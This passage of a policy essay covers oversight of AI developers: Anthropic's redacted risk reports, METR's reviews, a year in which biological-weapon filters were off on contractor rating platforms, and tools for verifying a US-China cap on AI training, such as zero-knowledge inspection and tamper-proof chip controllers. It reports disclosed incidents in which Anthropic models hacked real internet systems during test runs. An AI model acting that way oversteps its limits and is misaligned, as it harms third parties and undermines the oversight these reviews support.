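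Anthropic could make it harder to rewrite the redacted parts later by publishing a separate cryptographic commitment to each one. For now, the main protection is that Anthropic shares the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, any of whom might notice a change.

None of this helps with problems the company doesn't know about. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the record of what the filters would have blocked.

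Afterwards, Anthropic had another model search the saved conversations. It flagged 1,197 as high risk, nearly all from Anthropic's own teams or people testing the safeguards. Staff read the other 62 and found no clear misuse.

Anthropic published its first risk report in February, in the middle of this period, and the report did not cover the contractor platforms. Anthropic now rates the risk its models posed then as low rather than very low. Even a reviewer who had read the full, unredacted report would have missed the problem.

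An honest mistake like this is probably not a breach of SB 53, which exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. California does not appear to have fined anyone under the law yet. The best-documented lapses are those that companies report themselves, and a company can respond by changing its own rules. Anthropic (2026) says on its policy page that in 2024 it finished one round of safety tests three days after its own three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests.

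### What outside reviewers saw

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports, with different levels of access.

The arrangement began in 2025 with a pilot in which Anthropic (2025) assessed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. It redacted details that would help people misuse its models, and commercial information whose benefit to the public was too small to justify disclosure. METR received all the redacted text, and Anthropic asked it to judge the redactions as well as the argument. This is a useful safeguard because "commercially sensitive" is a broad category, and a company will tend to include too much in it.

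METR reviewed the section of the February 2026 report that argued Anthropic's models posed little catastrophic risk by automating research. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists the private evidence METR used, which included five redacted passages, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR (2026) published both its original review and the updated one, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines the updated review described.

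The review of the August report was more limited. In October Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". According to Mowshowitz, METR questioned the report's methodology. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review but removed nothing. METR made small changes in response to Anthropic's comments but did not alter any conclusions.

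A veto matters even if the company never uses it, because if Anthropic had blocked a harsher review than this one, readers might never have learned that it existed. METR expects different terms in future, following Anthropic's announcement about giving independent evaluators more access.

### What makes a reviewer independent

Anthropic's policy sensibly limits reviewers' financial and personal ties to the company. A reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people who do the work can't have family or romantic ties to anyone there. Reviewers should not depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue and reputation, which still allows them to depend on those companies heavily. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the choice of reviewer. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect some of the company's directors.

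In a full review under the policy, reviewers would see everything except what the law prevents Anthropic from sharing. They would also judge whether the redactions were justified, and could publish any criticism that didn't reveal confidential information. These terms are much better than the ones METR had in October.

Anthropic's policy requires a full review only if the report covers a model that could automate AI research and the redactions leave readers unable to judge the report's conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model has reached that level, and concluded in August that none had. Its executives, board and trustees decide whether the redactions prevent readers from judging the conclusions. The trustees can also ask for a review at any time, but had not done so when the August report came out. The EU code leaves less of this decision to the company, because signatories normally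 have to bring in independent evaluators for their most powerful models unless they can show that a model is as safe as one already assessed.

Reviewers also need to see more than the finished report. In 2026 Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs and disclosed three incidents in which its models had hacked real systems on the internet. Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, complained in a follow-up letter that the company had not fully answered whether there had been others (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026).

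Anthropic (2026) later explained that its automated search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed them in August while gathering material to send to METR, and found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Staff found the error before METR had read the files, because they had to prepare the records for someone else to check.

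## Checking an AI agreement between rival states

METR could review Anthropic's reports because the company trusted it with confidential passages and readers trusted it to be honest about them. The United States and China have no reviewer they both trust that much. If they agreed to limit AI development, each would want to see what the other was doing in its data centres, but would worry about what else visitors to its own might learn. A state that opens its data centres to a rival could lose a military advantage, which is more serious than the sales a company might lose by showing its filter to a competitor.

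In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but it does not call for a slowdown. It argues that society may need more time, that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together don't exist yet. Fortune (2026) reports that some experts favour a deal like those in nuclear arms control, with limits on both sides and ways to verify them.

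### How much inspection a deal can bear

Arms control is rare, even though countries spent about $2.7 trillion on their militaries in 2016 and rivals could often save money by agreeing to limit their weapons. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think the main obstacle is what else inspectors would see while checking compliance. They point out that the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, can't be the whole explanation, because a state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors go wherever they liked.

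In their model, one state might arm in secret and the other might inspect it. Let t be the chance that the inspecting state detects cheating. More thorough inspections raise t, but they may also expose the inspected state's weaknesses. A deal has to meet two conditions:

- t must be at least t_min, or the inspected state will do better by cheating.
- t must be no more than t_max, or the inspecting state will learn so much that it does better to attack, or to build up its own forces, than to keep the deal.

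If spies and satellites can't provide enough information on their own, a deal is possible only when

t_min ≤ t_max

A simplified example shows how this can fail. Suppose the inspected state would gain 30 from cheating successfully and lose 70 if caught. It expects to gain from cheating if 30 × (1 − t) is more than 70 × t, so t_min is 30%. If the inspecting state would be tempted to attack once t passed 60%, any level of inspection between 30% and 60% would work. But if the forbidden weapon were so powerful that successful cheating was worth 280, t_min would be 80%, and no level of inspection would satisfy both sides.

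The inspecting state can promise not to exploit what it learns, but nothing forces it to keep the promise. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed nothing of military use, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

States can also agree to limit only the activities they can monitor from outside. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the American and Soviet positions on a complete ban on nuclear tests differed only in how many inspections a year each side would accept. Soviet negotiators offered two or three, and the Americans came down to seven. Later that year the two countries banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which they could detect without inspectors, but did not ban underground tests.

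### Inspectors in Saddam Hussein's palaces

Iraq shows what can happen when a state has no banned weapons left to hide but still wants to hide its weaknesses. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations sent inspectors to make sure Iraq gave up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had hidden such programmes before, so the United States would accept only very intrusive inspections. After the 2003 invasion, investigators established that Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996 and no longer had the weapons, although it planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended.

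Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, explain that Iraq kept obstructing the inspectors because inspections could endanger Saddam Hussein's regime. The inspectors had to search the presidential palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam also lived there. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes was also in charge of his bodyguards. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to places like these. Meanwhile, the United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In recordings of his meetings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

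American officials mostly took Iraq's obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off the two countries would have made a deal and avoided the war. That is a bold claim, since the war had several causes, but the pattern of obstructed visits supports their explanation of Iraq's behaviour. A government that refused to open a data centre might likewise be protecting military secrets unrelated to the agreement.

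### Confirming a warhead without seeing its design

A technical device can raise t_max if it shows inspectors whether the other side is cheating and very little else. In the early 1980s, American negotiators proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union inspect each other's missile sites anywhere, at any time. They later realised that they couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in their own most sensitive factories. The treaty the two countries signed in 1987 relied on a narrower method, a sensor the Americans had devised for a missile factory. It would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

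Nuclear warheads are harder to check. A state that has promised to dismantle 100 of them could hand over fakes and keep the real ones, but it can't let inspectors look inside because the design is among its most valuable secrets. Earlier proposals used an "information barrier", a machine that measured the warhead and showed only a green or red light. But the machine might leak the measurements, or the owner might rig the light to deceive the inspector.

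*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston, 2014) proposes a method that never records the secret. Their 2012 paper, *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, explains the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to convince Bob that they hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same large random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles in them. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts those too. If the two totals match, the bags held the same number of marbles, but Bob can't work out that number because he doesn't know how many marbles were already in the buckets.

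The 2014 method replaces the marbles with neutrons:

1. The two sides agree on a reference warhead that both accept as genuine.
2. The owner secretly loads several detectors with a "negative" of the reference. Where many neutrons would pass through the warhead the detector starts with a low count, and where few would pass it starts with a high one.
3. The inspector chooses at random which detector to use on the reference and which on the warhead under test.
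4. A machine fires neutrons through both objects onto the detectors.
5. If the objects are the same, every part of both detectors ends with the same count.

Glaser and his colleagues used a final count of 5,000 in simulations. With that target, if 1,200 neutrons would reach one spot behind a real warhead, the owner loads that spot with 3,800. If a fake lets through 1,500, the total is 5,300. Random variation is about √5,000, or 71, so a difference of 300 is very unlikely to be chance.

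An owner trying to pass off a fake could load one detector to match it, but there is only a 50% chance that the inspector will use that detector on the fake rather than on the reference. The chance of the owner getting away with this five times in a row is 1 in 32. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 95% after five rounds.

The inspector learns that the tested object matches the reference without learning its shape, mass or contents. In simulations of the earlier version, the comparison detected the removal of 800 grams of plutonium from the core. Sébastien Philippe, Glaser, Goldston and others later tested the idea with real objects, and Cosmos magazine reports that they could compare the objects without revealing sensitive information.

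The inspectors don't learn whether the reference is a warhead. *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a review by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, notes that every object could pass and still be equivalent to an empty container. The inspectors could pick the reference from a missile in service, but they would have to guard it between inspections because each test needs it.

A failed test can also give secrets away. If the warhead is slightly off-centre, the edges of its parts appear on the detector. If the neutron source doesn't switch on, the inspector sees the owner's entire negative. A single measurement can take hours, so the two sides can't repeat it as often as a computer repeats a cryptographic test. Marleau and colleagues think letting the inspector choose at the last minute is valuable even without the rest of the method.

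### What inspectors would check under a cap on AI training

Under a hypothetical agreement, neither the United States nor China would train a model with more than 10^27 calculations, ten times the threshold in California's law. A cluster of 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 useful calculations a second would reach the cap in about 116 days.

Rival states could see part of what the other was doing without inspections. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships and relied on spies to check compliance, because a battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide. A data centre with 100,000 chips is also large and uses a conspicuous amount of electricity. But the same powers never agreed to limit aircraft, partly because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Chips are even more adaptable, since they can be used to train a forbidden model one week and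 to answer customers' questions the next, with no change visible from outside the building.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, examines how rival states could check an AI agreement under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. It assumes that a state could spread a training run over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better methods would quickly reduce the computing a given model needs. If that requirement halved every year, after three years a run just within a treaty's cap on computing could produce a model that would once have needed eight times as much. The report also assumes that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover that work too.

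Their proposal for data centres has two main parts. The first is simple, single-purpose verification hardware inside each data centre. The second is a data centre that both sides have inspected and that can run computations without revealing the data. For the training cap, these might work together as follows:

1. Each state declares its AI data centres, the number of chips in each and what work they do.
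2. The other state compares the declaration with satellite images, electricity use and sales records, and sends inspectors to count the chips.
3. Sealed devices on the cables between the chips keep an encrypted record of the data that passes through and publish a cryptographic commitment to it.
4. Inspectors choose short stretches of the record at random. The shared data centre repeats those calculations and reports only whether they match the declared work.

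If a country had two million chips, a hidden run on 100,000 of them would use 5% of its capacity. Sixty random checks would have about a 95% chance of including some of the hidden work. The two sides could choose the number of checks to get the level of confidence they needed. They would still need spies and satellites to look for undeclared data centres.

The records could contain a company's model weights and training methods, its customers' conversations and perhaps military plans. If the other side broke the encryption or tampered with the shared data centre, it might get all of this. Even simple measurements can reveal more than intended. A precise electricity meter, for example, might reveal when an intelligence agency was busiest. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) warns that better monitoring technology doesn't always make arms control easier, because the same information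 may help a rival gain a military advantage. Harack and colleagues list keeping AI equipment away from sensitive sites as good practice. Similar separation would have helped in Iraq.

With the shared data centre, the two sides need to agree on the hardware in one building instead of thousands. They could put the building in a neutral country. In this year's double-blind test of a Gemini model, by contrast, the secret questions went to enclaves on Google's own cloud.

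Harack and colleagues rated several kinds of agreement by whether states could verify them:

| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in AI computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
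| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The fourth row covers a cap on training. Five years is a long time for people who think, as the July signatories do, that AI companies could be close to automating their own research. Engineers have started work on the equipment. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a small group developing this kind of technology for data centres.

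Until the new verification tools are ready, a treaty would have to be blunter. David (in Somerville) (2026), who disclaims expertise, concludes in the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a pause agreed today would probably mean shutting data centres down and checking them with inspectors and satellites. The new tools would let the data centres reopen for permitted work. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the 1920s and 1930s. The great powers could have made tanks and military trucks easier to monitor by banning all motor vehicles, but civilians needed the vehicles too much. Many businesses now depend on data centres in the same way, so better tools would make a treaty less disruptive to business as well as easier to check.

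### A second processor to enforce the rules

Inspectors may discover a breach only after the forbidden model exists. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes hardware that would prevent the breach. The design, called flexHEG, puts each AI chip in a sealed case with a second, much simpler processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through this processor, which can read, block or encrypt it.

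For a training cap, the second processor could count the calculations used to train a model and block any beyond the limit. It could also enforce other rules, such as a limit on training data or a requirement to test large models during training. If anyone tried to open the case, sensors would make both chips erase their secrets and blow tiny fuses that permanently disabled the AI chip. The sensors would have to be very reliable, since a false alarm would destroy an expensive chip.

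The second processor's design would be open source, so engineers from both countries could look for flaws and hidden functions. The processor would send no information without the owner's permission, and it should be able to work in a data centre with no outside connection. A rival would therefore learn much less than it would from inspectors. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the chips would raise t_max, and they would also reduce the temptation to cheat if cheating rarely worked.

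It is not yet clear how well the case would resist tampering. Hobbyist equipment was enough to forge attestations from ordinary server processors, and here the attacker could be a government with its own laboratories and unlimited access to the chips. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but uncertain how secure it would be. They expected the research to take several years. They were building a demonstration from ordinary parts for less than $5,000 a unit, including the AI chip, but did not intend it to meet all the security requirements.

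### Who could change the rules

A fixed limit of 10^27 calculations would soon be out of date, so the two sides would need a way to change it. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the second processor accept new rules only if a minimum number of authorised parties have signed them. Suppose nine organisations hold signing keys, four from each side and one neutral, and a change needs six signatures. Neither side could change the rules without at least one signature from the other, even with the neutral party's help, and a thief would have to steal six keys to do so.

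Petrie and colleagues also want chips to stop working unless they receive regular updates, perhaps every three months, so that nobody can keep using old rules or unpatched software. But either side could then stop every chip, including its own, by refusing to sign the next update. It might accept that loss if its rival depended on AI more.

The proposed solution is to let any chip return permanently to a minimal set of rules, such as a limit on how many chips can work together. A refusal to sign would then stop large training runs but not smaller uses. This option would also prevent the signatories from gradually forcing more intrusive rules on chip owners. A state could still use its veto to halt its rival's most advanced research, so both sides would have to accept that risk before buying the chips.

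Publishing the design doesn't prove that a factory followed it. Chinese officials might suspect an American supplier of adding a hidden function, and American officials might suspect a Chinese factory of leaving out the restrictions. Petrie and colleagues suggest monitoring the supply chain in ways that satisfy all parties, including random inspections. Both sides could, for instance, choose finished processors at random and take them apart.

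Randomly sampling chips would probably expose a state that broke the training cap, because it would need roughly 100,000 altered chips. But sampling, like spot checks on a company's answers, could easily miss a few chips that a spy had altered for a particular ministry. The ministry could protect itself by picking its chips at random from a large shipment, so that the supplier couldn't know which ones it would get.

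The inspectors would also have to watch for factories that secretly made chips without the second processor. This would be easier than watching every data centre, because only a few factories can make advanced AI chips. Chips already in use are a bigger problem because they have no second processor. A treaty would need to rely on devices in data centres, or wait for the old chips to wear out.

### What the two governments have agreed

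The agreements that the United States and China reached in 2026 don't require any such checks. After a summit in Washington in September, they announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", the term President Trump prefers. Wu writes in *China and the US agree* (2026) that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. The incident channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but neither side can check that the other is reporting everything.

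Xi urged safeguards at the summit while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times' *Under human control*, 2026). About a week later, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies (The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was more positive in November, when he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Such an exchange would be useful preparation for a stricter agreement and would not require either side to open a data centre to inspectors.

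Later that month, in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this will work. The agreement will also be very hard to verify. Harack and colleagues expect checks on AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even after five years of work, because few governments would let a rival examine the software in their missiles.

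Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, argue that verification could widen the range of risks on which the two countries can cooperate. But the country that was behind might still reject a cap that both sides could verify perfectly. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't agree to a pace that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. Coe and Vaynman's model also allows for rewards, since the inspecting state makes concessions in return for compliance. The United States could offer to sell China more advanced chips, which would be less risky if the chips themselves enforced the cap.
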